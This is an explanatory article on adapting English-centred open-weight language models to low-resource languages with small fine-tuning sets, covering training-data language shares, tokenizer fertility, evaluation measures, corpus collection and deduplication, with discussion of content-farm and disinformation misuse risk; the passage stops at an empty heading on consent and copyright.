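# Adapting English-centred open language models to low-resource languages with small fine-tuning sets, and the misuse risk this creates

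## What it means to adapt an English-centred model to another language

In *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama, a language model trained mostly on English, on 40,000 Italian news articles. Native Italian speakers distinguished the largest version's news passages from human-written ones with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

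Adapting a model to another language is ordinary work in language technology. A few companies train large models at great expense, mostly on English, and people who want a model for another language start from one of those and train it further on that language. The Italian result made this practice a safety concern. Many language communities had, in a sense, been protected by accident, because nobody had built a good model for their language and so nobody could cheaply flood them with machine-written text. Content farms, websites that publish cheap text in bulk for advertising money, were already using AI in at least 16 languages when Puccetti and colleagues wrote their paper.

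### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Pretraining sets the weights. A program feeds the model real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every token xₜ in the text. The quantity being averaged is 0.7 for a token to which the model assigned a probability of one half, and 6.9 for a token to which it assigned one in a thousand. Weights that keep the average low over a trillion tokens capture spelling, grammar, style and many facts. To generate text, a program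 draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

Nothing in the procedure is specific to one language, so developers can continue training an English-trained model on Italian newspapers with the same objective. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of text is called fine-tuning, and when the text is plain documents it is usually called continued pretraining. The amount of text used for continued pretraining varies widely. The Italian experiment used 40,000 articles. According to *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026), Swallow, a Japanese adaptation of Llama 3.1, used 210 billion Japanese tokens, which is thousands of times more text.

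Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. It will write the rest of a newspaper report from the first lines, but it may follow a request with more requests, since a page that contains one often contains several. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the third generation of Llama, says that the pretrained model "does not yet follow instructions". Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow them by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good answers. Meta also ran further rounds of training guided by human preferences between rival answers. Developers often publish both the base model and the instruction-tuned model, as Meta did for all three sizes of Llama 3.1.

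The difference matters for misuse as well as for usefulness. Meta trained its models to handle harmful requests safely in the second stage, so the base version lacks this training. Some misuse also doesn't require a model that responds to requests. Puccetti and colleagues generated their Italian news articles by giving the model the first 30 tokens of a real article and letting it continue.

All of this depends on the model being open-weight, which means that its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. A company that keeps a model behind its own website can monitor what people ask for and close accounts, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the model, and it cannot recall the file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models as customizable and offers them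 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them. People do modify open models, and Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemma 4 open-source LLM family* reports Google's count of more than 100,000 variants of its open Gemma models.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the expensive part of the work, the original training. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) describe training the largest version of the first Llama on 2,048 graphics processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. Puccetti and colleagues estimated that repeating one of their training runs, including text generation, would cost about $100, which buys some fifty processor-hours at the rental price they quote.

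### How much of the training text is English

The amount of non-English text in the first Llama's training data has to be inferred from the sources used. Two collections of web pages made up 82% of the training mix, and both had passed through a filter meant to keep only English. The only source that deliberately included other languages was Wikipedia, which made up 4.5% of the mix and covered 20 languages, including Italian and English.

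In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) ran a language identifier over the model's training documents and found that 89.7% were in English. The identifier could not classify another 8.4%, partly because it included program code. All other languages together made up less than 2%; German had the largest share, at 0.17%, and Italian had 0.11%. They warned that the model "may not be suitable for use in other languages". For Llama 3, Meta raised the multilingual portion to 8% of the tokens but did not report each language's share.

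Since then, disclosure has mostly got worse. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training data of its 2025 models as "mostly English" and gives no further breakdown. Takase and Honda made each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt, ran a language identifier over them, and used the mix of languages in the output to estimate the mix in the training data. For Llama 2, where the true shares are public, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (a rank correlation of 0.77 or 0.80, depending on model size). Rank correlation measures agreement in the order of the languages and is little guide to the accuracy of the exact percentages, but the Llama 3.1 estimate provides some evidence on that too. It puts all languages other than English at 7.7%, very near Meta's own 8%.

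| Training text | Year | English | Italian | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2023 | about 82% or more | not published | published recipe |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 89.7% | 0.11% | published document count |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 92.3% | 0.1% | estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 74.9% | 0.9% | estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 73.4% (and 22.8% Chinese) | 0.1% | estimate by Takase and Honda |
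| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | | 43.0% | 2.8% | sample by Takase and Honda |

In the last row, Italian makes up nearly 3% of the archive but around a thirtieth of that share in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, so these models are much more skewed towards English than the web is.

The percentages are also misleading because the totals are so large. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, so if Italian's share of the tokens matched its 0.11% share of the documents, the model trained on about 2 billion tokens of Italian. Llama 3.1's 0.1% of 15.6 trillion would be roughly 15 billion. Nobody has published a figure for the first Llama, but Wikipedia made up 4.5% of its 1.4 trillion tokens, or 63 billion, and an even split among the 20 languages would give Italian about 3 billion. (The split was surely not even, and the total counts repeated passes over the same pages.) By comparison,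 40,000 news articles at a thousand tokens each come to 40 million tokens. On these rough numbers, the "mostly English" model had probably already trained on many times more Italian than the fine-tuning set contained. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out and refined Italian the model had partly learned, rather than teaching it the language from nothing.

A small share can also support more ability than expected. In tests by Takase and Honda, a version of Gemma 3 solved 84% of a set of school mathematics problems in Swahili, against 96% in English. This is evidence that the model understands Swahili, but only weak evidence that it writes the language well.

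Developers have reasons to keep the share of other languages in their training data small. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes choosing the amount of multilingual data by experiment, to balance English and multilingual test scores. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on an open model with a trillion parameters, puts multilingual text at 4% of the training data, half of it in Romance languages. Its experiments found that poorer-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could noticeably lower the model's scores in English and Chinese, so a developer who competes on those scores has little to gain from adding more Arabic.

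It is less clear how the non-English share is changing. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), of the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, write that it keeps falling as models grow. In the Llama family, however, it rose between the second and third generations, although Italian's portion hardly changed. The overall imbalance is not in dispute. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which presents a model built around Korean, describes English and Chinese as the only languages with both mature data and several leading open models. Some groups train models from scratch instead, such as *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which covers all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 more. Most language communities cannot pay for that, so adaptation remains the usual approach.

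A developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide to the languages in a model's training data. According to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was trained on 20 natural languages but supports seven. Meta pretrained its first Llama 3 models on multilingual text but intended them for use only in English. A base model may therefore be more useful in an unlisted language than the list suggests, for both legitimate use and misuse.

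### Two meanings of "low-resource"

People call a language low-resource in two situations that have little to do with each other.

Walliserdeutsch, a group of Swiss German dialects spoken by about 100,000 people in the canton of Valais, is low-resource in the strict sense that very little text exists to train a model on, however much any developer spends. *Low-Resource Languages LLM Disinformation is Within Reach* (Kucharavy, Seppey et al., 2025) describes it as mainly spoken, with no standard spelling and no public written record. Speakers write it as they pronounce it, and pronunciation varies so much by valley and generation that they can often tell where a stranger grew up. Most German speakers cannot understand it.

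Italian was low-resource only for the first Llama, whose developers had filtered out most of the available Italian text. Puccetti and colleagues put the Italian Wikipedia at about 500,000 articles, but it passed a million in 2013 and now has almost two million. Newspapers, books and a few percent of the public web add to this, making Italian one of the best-documented languages. A different training mix can fix this kind of scarcity, as EuroLLM's developers set out to show, but it cannot help a language in which little text exists.

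Many languages fall in between, and the usual measure, the number of Wikipedia articles, can hide which kind of case a language is. The Northern Sámi Wikipedia has 7,907 articles, many of them automatic entries about towns, and some 400,000 words in all, about as many as a handful of novels. The edition in Ladin, a small Romance language of the Italian Alps, has over 183,000 articles and 40 active registered users, and it quadrupled in five months of 2022. That is too much for 40 people to have written by hand, so article count alone would misplace Ladin among languages with far more native writing.

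So a success in Italian does not carry over to Walliserdeutsch. The Italian experiment used an existing collection of news, but nobody can assemble 40,000 articles in a dialect that has no newspapers. The base model had probably already trained on billions of Italian tokens, while for Walliserdeutsch it could draw only on what it had learned from related languages such as Standard German. Walliserdeutsch also has no settled spelling, so each variant of a word appears less often and the model has less data to learn it from.

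Lack of knowledge also limits adapted models. Takase and Honda compared Japanese models from several developers and found that scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used for training on Japanese text. Total training computation, most of it used on English, did not explain the scores. The relationship accounted for only a little over half the variation, and the result is for one language. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a community with almost no text in its own language cannot expect a model to learn much about it from English text.

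This does not prove that adaptation fails for languages with little text. Kucharavy and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on 15 short Walliserdeutsch texts. The model partly imitated the dialect, and its output passed as genuine more easily with French-speaking neighbours than with native speakers. Having a large relative like German presumably helped, so adaptation would be harder for a language without one. Puccetti and colleagues say they do not expect good results with every language and every model, and Kucharavy and colleagues say other low-resource languages need their own tests.

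### Two people with the same questions

Two people need to know how far adaptation can go. One is building a model for a language community: a university group, say, or a broadcaster, or volunteers who want their language to work on a phone. Their task runs roughly in this order:

1. Choose a base model and measure what it already knows of the language.
2. Gather documents, clean them, and decide how many are enough.
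3. Train the model on them without wrecking the abilities it had before.
4. Teach it to follow instructions in the language.
5. Put its writing in front of native readers and see whether they accept it.

The other is judging what the same ease gives a bad actor, perhaps for an election authority, a bank's fraud team or the developer of the base model. This task starts where the first one ends, since a text that native readers accept is also a text that could deceive them:

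1. Establish from tests with native readers how well adapted text passes as human.
2. Compare that with what a bad actor could do already, by hiring writers, translating from English or using a commercial chatbot. The difference is the marginal risk.
3. Find out whether readers or software can detect the text under realistic conditions.
4. Check which of the original model's safeguards survive the further training.
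5. Decide what to release, to whom and in what form.

Puccetti and colleagues published 15,000 news passages generated by their fine-tuned models so that others could work on detection, but they did not release the models.

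## Choosing a base model and measuring what it already knows

Fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of documents can adapt a model to a language only if the model has already learned most of what it needs. Developers therefore start by measuring how much of the language each candidate base model knows. People assessing misuse risk need the same measurements to tell which languages anyone could adapt a model to and which would still take substantial work.

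### Why a small fine-tuning set can be enough

Models described as English-only are usually trained on some text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022), Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer examined the training text of several such models. Even where other languages made up less than 1% of a corpus, which is within the error of a good language filter, they accounted for hundreds of millions of tokens. The models performed better in languages that had more text in the training data.

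Stray text can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3's 84% on school mathematics in Swahili is hard to attribute to Swahili mathematics in its training data. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Chris Wendler and colleagues looked for the reason inside Llama 2. The model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. Wendler and colleagues applied that conversion to the earlier layers too, using prompts in languages such as French and Chinese that had one correct next word. In the middle layers the correct word was already recognisable, but its English version was more probable than the version in the prompt's language until near the end of the stack.

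Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined this in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used largely the same internal features to represent smallness and oppositeness, and separate features to track the language of the answer. In a comparison of two models, the larger one shared more of its features across languages.

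If that explanation is right, fine-tuning on a new language mostly has to teach the model to read and write it, and can leave the middle layers unchanged. In *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2026) adapted three models to ten languages with only 30,000 sentences per language. Training just the top two and bottom two layers worked better than training the whole model. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they also changed the training objective, and training fewer weights on so little text reduces overfitting. *Lugha-Llama*, a Princeton paper describing a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to African languages, provides a similar hint. Adding English mathematical text to the training mix raised the model's scores on mathematics problems in those languages.

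In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) trained a small English model on pairs of translated sentences so that its representation of an Estonian, Turkish, Indonesian or Swahili sentence moved close to that of the English one. The adapted models roughly matched models trained from scratch on two to four times as much text, and beat an English model that had continued training on the same sentences by 3.6 percentage points on average. However, all of these models were weak. On a reasoning test with two possible answers, the adapted models scored between 51% and 55%, so matching the models trained from scratch means little more than that both were slightly better than guessing.

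Text in related languages also helps. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Tyler Chang and colleagues trained thousands of small models covering about 250 languages. For a language with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as enlarging its own dataset by up to a third. The benefit depended mainly on how similar the grammars were, and shared vocabulary added little.

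None of these explanations gives much reason for optimism about a small language with no large relative. Text in other languages leaks into English corpora roughly in proportion to how much of it is online. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) set out to collect text in South African languages but found only 819,000 training tokens of isiNdebele, against 2.5 billion of Afrikaans, so an English corpus is unlikely to contain much isiNdebele by accident. The evidence for shared representations comes mostly from large languages with single-token words, which the model recognises easily.

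Rare scripts make that recognition harder. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured how tokenizers handle 20 African languages, including Bambara in both the Latin alphabet and N'Ko, an alphabet devised for West African languages. GPT-5's tokenizer used 2.4 tokens per word for the Latin version and 10.9 for the N'Ko one. The language is the same, but the model receives the N'Ko text as a long string of fragments it has rarely seen in training, and it has to assemble them into words before any shared concept can help.

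### Fertility and what it costs

Fertility is the quickest check, and needs only the tokenizer. Take a sample of native text, count its tokens N and its words W, and compute

F = N / W.

GPT-5's tokenizer uses about 1.2 tokens per word for English. A much higher figure for another language means the tokenizer has few vocabulary entries for that language and splits its words into pieces, down to single bytes if necessary.

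Comparing a language with English requires the same text in both. Somide divides one fertility by the other, P = F(language) / F(English), and treats the result as the relative price of saying the same thing. That holds only if both versions have the same number of words. Zulu often packs an English phrase into one word. If a Zulu translation had 70 words for every 100 in English, Somide's ratio of 2.26 would correspond to only 1.6 times as many tokens. Dividing the token totals directly, N(language) / N(English), avoids the problem. Somide's ratios are still useful for comparing tokenizers on one language, because the word counts then stay the same:

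| Fertility relative to English (Somide) | GPT-5 and gpt-oss | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Gemma 4 uses the fewest tokens on average of the eleven tokenizers in the main comparison, but the average is a poor guide to any one language. Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as gpt-oss for Amharic, which has its own script, but gpt-oss is the better choice for Hausa and Yoruba. None of the tokenizers handles N'Ko well.

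Yamaguchi and colleagues counted the tokens in a standard set of translated sentences. Burmese, Sinhala and Telugu each needed at least 6.8 times as many tokens as English in all three models they tested (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). Gemma 2's vocabulary is eight times the size of Llama 2's, so a bigger vocabulary doesn't help much unless it includes tokens suited to the target language.

A news article that comes to 1,000 tokens in English would come to at least 6,800 in Burmese. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens at once (its context length), enough for four such articles in English but only about 60% of one in Burmese. Llama 3.1, which uses Llama 3's tokenizer, can take in 128,000 tokens, enough for 128 of the English articles but only 18 of the Burmese ones.

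Running costs rise by the same factor, because the model generates one token at a time. On a rented processor that costs $2 an hour and produces 50 tokens a second, writing 10,000 articles takes 56 hours and costs $111 in English, compared with 378 hours and $756 in Burmese. Generating many articles in parallel would lower both costs but leave the ratio about the same. Training on a given set of articles also becomes at least 6.8 times as expensive, because the part of the computation that compares each token with every earlier one in the article grows with the square of the length, or about 46 times.

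High fertility doesn't rule a model out, because a builder can add target-language tokens to the vocabulary and train the new entries on whatever text is available. But if two candidates are otherwise similar, the one with lower fertility will be cheaper to run.

### Loss per character

Fertility describes the tokenizer and says nothing about whether the model can predict the language. For that, run the model over native text that it hasn't trained on, add up the loss, and divide by the number of characters C:

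loss per character = −(1/C) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Most training software reports loss per token, or perplexity, which is e raised to that loss. Neither is reliable for comparing models with different tokenizers. If two models assign the same probability to a 60-character sentence, they have the same total loss, say 48. But if one tokenizer splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 48, the loss per token is 4.0 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, and their perplexities are 55 and 2.7. Per character, both have a loss of 0.8. Per-token measures therefore favour the model whose tokenizer splits the language into more pieces. Once a model has produced the first byte of a Burmese letter, for example, the next byte is easy to predict, and these easy predictions lower the average loss. Cruz and colleagues decline to compare their perplexities with other models' for the same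 reason.

Some developers divide by bytes instead of characters and use base-2 logarithms, which gives bits per byte. This works equally well for comparing models on one text, but it is unsuitable for comparing languages, because a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Burmese or Amharic letter takes three.

The test text must be new to the model. Well-known test sets are a bad choice, and so is Wikipedia, which almost every developer trains on. Recent local news or unpublished writing is safer. The score is useful for ranking candidate models on the same text and later for showing whether training has helped, but it means little on its own.

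### How often the model slips into English

A model may predict a language well and still fail to keep writing in it. To measure this, give the model n prompts in the target language, run a language identifier over each line it writes, and compute

slip rate = (outputs with at least one line in another language) / n.

For a base model, the prompts should be the openings of native documents. If the true slip rate is 5%, an estimate from 200 outputs will usually be within about three percentage points of it.

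Kelly Marchisio and colleagues built a test of this kind for 15 languages in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024). Base models and English-centred instruction-tuned models were especially prone to answering in the wrong language. Complex prompts and more random sampling from the model's probabilities made the problem worse, while putting a few examples in the prompt reduced it. These findings are consistent with what Wendler and colleagues saw inside Llama 2. If the English word is more probable than the target-language word through much of the model, some failures in the last layers should cause the model to output the English word, although nobody has shown that this is the usual cause.

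The check works less well for the languages where it is most needed, because language identifiers also need training text. An identifier that wasn't trained on Walliserdeutsch will probably label it German or Dutch. A native speaker who reads a hundred outputs is more reliable.

The two measurements are most useful together. A low loss per character with frequent slips suggests that the model has learned the language but defaults to English, which a modest amount of training may well fix. If the loss is high compared with other candidates, the model hasn't learned the language, and a small fine-tuning set is unlikely to make up for that.

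### Prompting, translating, adapting or starting from scratch

The cheapest option is to use the model without further training. A user can write a prompt in the target language with a few solved examples, or translate the request into English and the model's answer back. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared these two methods with three kinds of training: continued pretraining on target-language text, continued pretraining with a new vocabulary, and instruction tuning on machine-translated examples. They tested three mostly English models (Llama 2 7B, MPT-7B and Phi-2) in Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai. The tasks included finding names in a text, mathematics and summarising.

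Prompting and translation outperformed the trained models in nearly all cases, often by a wide margin, though there was no clear pattern in which of the two did better. To find out why, Toukmaji and Flanigan counted how often a model gave a permitted answer, correct or not, such as 0 or 1 when the prompt asked for one of those. The trained models did this less often. They also predicted the test prompts less well than before training, and Toukmaji and Flanigan concluded that training had made the models forget what they could do.

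This result doesn't hold for all adaptation. Forgetting explains why a model trained on Hausa gets worse at following a format, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model gets worse at predicting Hausa. That suggests something went wrong in the training itself, perhaps poor text or badly chosen settings. Toukmaji and Flanigan limit their explanation to their own training environment. The Lugha-Llama project got the opposite result with a newer base model and 10 billion tokens of further training. Scores on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages that Toukmaji and Flanigan also used, rose by up to 8 points over the original Llama 3.1. None of these tests measures whether the writing sounds native, which was the point of the Italian experiment.

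The comparison shows that a builder should first try the options that need no training, because they cost almost nothing and training can do harm. Solved examples use up the context, so prompting suffers most in the languages with the highest tokenizer fertility. Translation requires a decent translator for the language, and its errors carry over into the answer. Such translators are getting easier to find. *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes models that run on a phone or laptop with no internet connection. Translation will often be good enough for answering questions, but it is less attractive for a newspaper or a novel because translated text tends to read like a translation.

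If training is worthwhile, the next choice is between an English-centred base model and one designed to be multilingual. An English-centred model usually has stronger general abilities and better tools, and many people have adapted it before. A multilingual model should have a better vocabulary and more text in the target language, but the two types differ less than their names suggest. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* (2026) introduces the first model from a European research consortium, which trained it on about 10 trillion tokens covering some 35 languages. English, mathematics and program code make up 80% of that training data, which is comparable to the estimated 75% English share in Gemma 3.

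The remaining 20% still comes to two trillion tokens. Spread over about 35 languages, that would average nearly 60 billion each, roughly four times the rough estimate for Italian in Llama 3.1, although the smallest languages surely got far less. The consortium also trained its own tokenizer for European languages, with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Because the vocabulary is so large, the tables that link tokens to the model's internal representations take up 2.1 billion of its 9.1 billion parameters, or nearly a quarter, according to the counts on OpenEuroLLM's model card. According to the announcement, the model performs best in high-resource languages, has had no instruction tuning or safety training, and will not refuse requests, so anyone who adapts it has to supply both kinds of training. *EuroLLM-22B* is an alternative with an instruction-tuned version.

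Only large companies could once consider training a model from scratch. In autumn 2026 the South African start-up Vambo AI released MORENA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that covers English, French and 12 African languages, including Hausa, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiNdebele, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). 葉 (2026) reports in *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* that the training took about 22,000 processor-hours and cost around $40,000. That is 400 times the cost of an Italian fine-tuning run, but a university or a small company could afford it.

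MORENA scored 1.408 bits per byte on African text, better than all 25 models it was tested against. This means it assigned each successive byte a probability of about 38% on average. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed roughly 11 times as much computation and did worse, and Llama 3.2 used 1.5 times as many tokens for the same text. MORENA, which was trained from scratch, also beat the 8-billion-parameter Lugha-Llama, which was adapted from an English-centred model, in 8 of the 12 languages.

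A margin of 8 to 4 against a model five times larger is impressive, but bits per byte measures text prediction, not reasoning. A model this small will have learned less about the world than a large English-centred one, which may matter more to the builder than a few hundredths of a bit. Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning MORENA before use, so the model is best treated as another base to adapt.

Training a model from scratch doesn't solve the shortage of text in a low-resource language. MzansiLM, a 125-million-parameter model for South African languages, got 65% of its training tokens from Afrikaans and 0.02% from isiNdebele. A model trained only on isiNdebele would have far too little text to learn from, so it makes sense to train on isiNdebele together with its close relative isiZulu.

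### What current open models already cover

For the larger European languages, ordinary use often requires no adaptation. Meta lists Italian among the languages Llama 3.1 supports, so someone who wants Italian text might start with the downloaded model and skip fine-tuning. Coverage drops quickly beyond these languages. In a 2024 evaluation of open models in European languages, Klaudia Thellmann and colleagues found that the models did considerably better in Romance and Germanic languages than in Slavic and Baltic ones. Developers have added a lot of multilingual text since then. Somide notes that Llama 4's training included 200 languages and ten times as many multilingual tokens as Llama 3's.

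Gemma 3's Swahili score is encouraging for the major African languages. But a $40,000 model predicted African-language text better than models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, which it wouldn't have done if those companies had made full use of the available text. Adaptation probably still helps in these languages, more with the quality of the writing than with basic comprehension.

Below that level there are few published tests. Bambara in N'Ko gets almost no support from any tokenizer Somide examined, and a language like Walliserdeutsch may not appear in any test set. The only way to find out what a model knows of such a language is to run the checks on text from the community. A few dozen pages that have never been online are enough to begin.

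## Gathering documents and deciding how many are enough

Adapting a base model takes far more text than testing one, and little text is available in most languages. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed almost 100 snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl and obtained text in 1,868 combinations of language and script, not counting English. Only 203 of these have at least 10,000 documents. For each of the rest, the collection has too few documents to match the 40,000 articles used in the Italian experiment, whether the purpose is legitimate or harmful.

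### Where the text comes from

News archives are usually the best source, because they contain edited, modern prose about local matters. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) built an Armenian corpus from one author's 15-year crawl of public news sites. The crawl had stored each article's title and body in a database, so there were almost no menus or adverts to remove. After cleaning, 4.37 million articles remained, more than in the Armenian portion of any of the three large web collections they used for comparison.

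Wikipedia is free to reuse, but its editions in low-resource languages are small. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) combined two web collections with the Somali Wikipedia, whose 9,021 articles supplied 2.5 million of the roughly 588 million tokens. In some editions, such as the Ladin one, many articles may also have been generated automatically.

Web crawls supply most of the text for most languages. HPLT, a European project that builds text collections from web archives, put 29 billion documents in version 3.0 of its dataset. The table gives counts for several languages. The Italian figure comes from *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model. The South Slavic figures come from *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), which describes a 2024 crawl named CLASSLA-web 2.0.

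| Language | Documents | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 219 million | FineWeb2 |
| Slovenian | 4.8 million | CLASSLA-web 2.0 |
| Armenian | 3.6 million | HPLT version 2 |
| Macedonian | 2.1 million | CLASSLA-web 2.0 |
| Somali | 970,000 | HPLT version 2 |
| Montenegrin | 790,000 | CLASSLA-web 2.0 |
| Pashto | 470,000 | HPLT version 2 |

The document counts have little to do with the number of speakers. Pashto has tens of millions of speakers and Slovenian has about two million. A low count can also mean that nobody has looked hard for documents. *PashtoCorp* (2026) gathered 2.8 million Pashto documents, six times as many as HPLT version 2 had.

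Books offer long, carefully edited texts, but someone has to scan them, and scanning introduces errors. *Institutional Books* (2026), which processes scanned volumes from Harvard Library, found that misread citations, table headers and lists of Roman numerals interfered with its language detection. Older books also use older spelling, which a model will imitate.

Religious texts exist in more languages than any other kind of writing. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained mainly on scripture will write like scripture, so it will be of little use to broadcasters or fraudsters.

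For languages that are mostly spoken rather than written, recordings may be the largest untapped source. Scottish Gaelic has about 150 million tokens of digital text, plus thousands of hours of mid-20th-century recordings that researchers are working to transcribe automatically, according to *Synthesising a Corpus of Gaelic Traditional Narrative with Cross-Lingual Text Expansion* (Lamb, Han and colleagues, 2025). *Walliserdeutsch*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, describes a corpus of a local radio station's daily bulletins from late 2012 to mid-2013. Idiap knew of no other substantial source for the dialect and had to transcribe part of the audio itself.

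### Identifying the language

The first cleaning step is to keep only documents in the target language. Language identification software does this well on clean test sentences but much less well on the web, partly because small languages are so rare there. Suppose a crawl of 10 million pages contains 1,000 in the target language, and the software mislabels one in a thousand of the others as being in that language. The resulting corpus will contain about 10,000 mislabelled pages and at most 1,000 correct ones, so over 90% of it will be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues found contamination at this level in some corpora for small languages related to a larger one.

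In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label lines of real web text, and collected 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. GlotLID, the language identifier used for FineWeb2, scored 96.5 out of 100 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it supports. The two tests cover different languages, so the gap is only a rough measure. For many small languages, GlotLID's training text is mostly the Bible, and it tends to select religious pages from the web, which makes the resulting corpora even more religious.

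Closely related languages cause the most trouble for language identifiers. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, report that half of the "Bosnian" in HPLT 3.0 was Serbian in the Latin alphabet. The identifier had been trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic, so it had no label for Latin-script Serbian. It also labelled program code, broken characters and languages it didn't support as Ligurian, a regional language of northern Italy. Their new version added Latin-script Serbian and a label for text that isn't language, but it still made frequent errors on the Balkan languages. Requiring two identifiers to agree reduced false matches on the standard tests, but the two never agreed on posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, so this rule would have discarded all of those posts.

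An easier remedy is to filter documents using a list of words that are common in the target language and rare in others. Penedo and colleagues removed documents that contained none of these words, unless the web address pointed to the language, and the share of correct documents rose by almost 30% in some of the three languages they audited. A native speaker can draw up such a list in an afternoon.

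Checking a document's script isn't enough to identify its language when several languages share that script. Armenian has its own alphabet, and GlotLID accepted 98.3% of the Armenian news archive. But *PashtoCorp* keeps documents in which at least 70% of the words use a range of characters that also covers Arabic, Persian and Urdu. This test removes English but can't distinguish Pashto from those languages, so some of the 2.8 million documents may not be in Pashto.

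### Removing duplicates

Repeated documents waste training time and make a model more likely to memorise text. A program can easily find exact copies by converting each document to lower case, standardising the spaces and computing a short fingerprint. Keeping one document per fingerprint removed 13.8% of the Somali documents and 11.1% of the Pashto ones.

News needs a second pass, because papers reprint agency reports with small changes. The usual method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two sets A and B is the share of all their sequences that they have in common:

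J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long. The program instead applies many random hash functions, which turn sequences into numbers, and for each function it keeps the document's lowest number. Two documents have the same lowest number with probability J. Arakelyan and colleagues used 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as possible duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

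P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴,

which is 5% for J = 0.5, 65% for J = 0.72 and over 99.9% for J = 0.9.

If an editor replaces the first 60 words of a 300-word report, the two versions share 236 of 356 sequences, so J falls to 0.66 and the method catches the pair only about 41% of the time. This pass still removed another 16.9% of the Armenian articles, after exact matching had removed 6.5%.

Duplicates shared between training and test data also make test results unreliable. Arakelyan and colleagues compared the Armenian parts of three public collections with ten test sets and found that between 7.9% and 17.4% of documents shared at least one 13-word sequence with them. FineWeb2 had the highest rate, and its Armenian training portion also overlapped its own test portion. Nearly all the overlap was with test sets drawn from the web, which measure text prediction. A builder should therefore remove duplicates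 before setting test documents aside, or the loss per character will look better than it is.

### Machine-translated pages

None of these steps catches machine-translated pages, which are in the right language and may have no duplicate. A model trained on such pages learns translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translations. Neither the FineWeb2 pipeline nor the Armenian one includes a step designed to catch them.

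Human inspection is an alternative, and it is more practical for a small language than for a large one. For CLASSLA-web 2.0, the largest websites in all seven languages were checked by hand. Annotators reviewing samples of HPLT version 3.0 could mark a document as unnatural. At a minute per page, a native speaker can read ten pages from each of the 200 largest sites in about 33 hours, and can exclude a whole site at once.

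Some translated text is worth keeping if someone has checked it. The Armenian project translated mathematics and science problems to teach the model knowledge that was missing from its news articles.

### Consent and copyright

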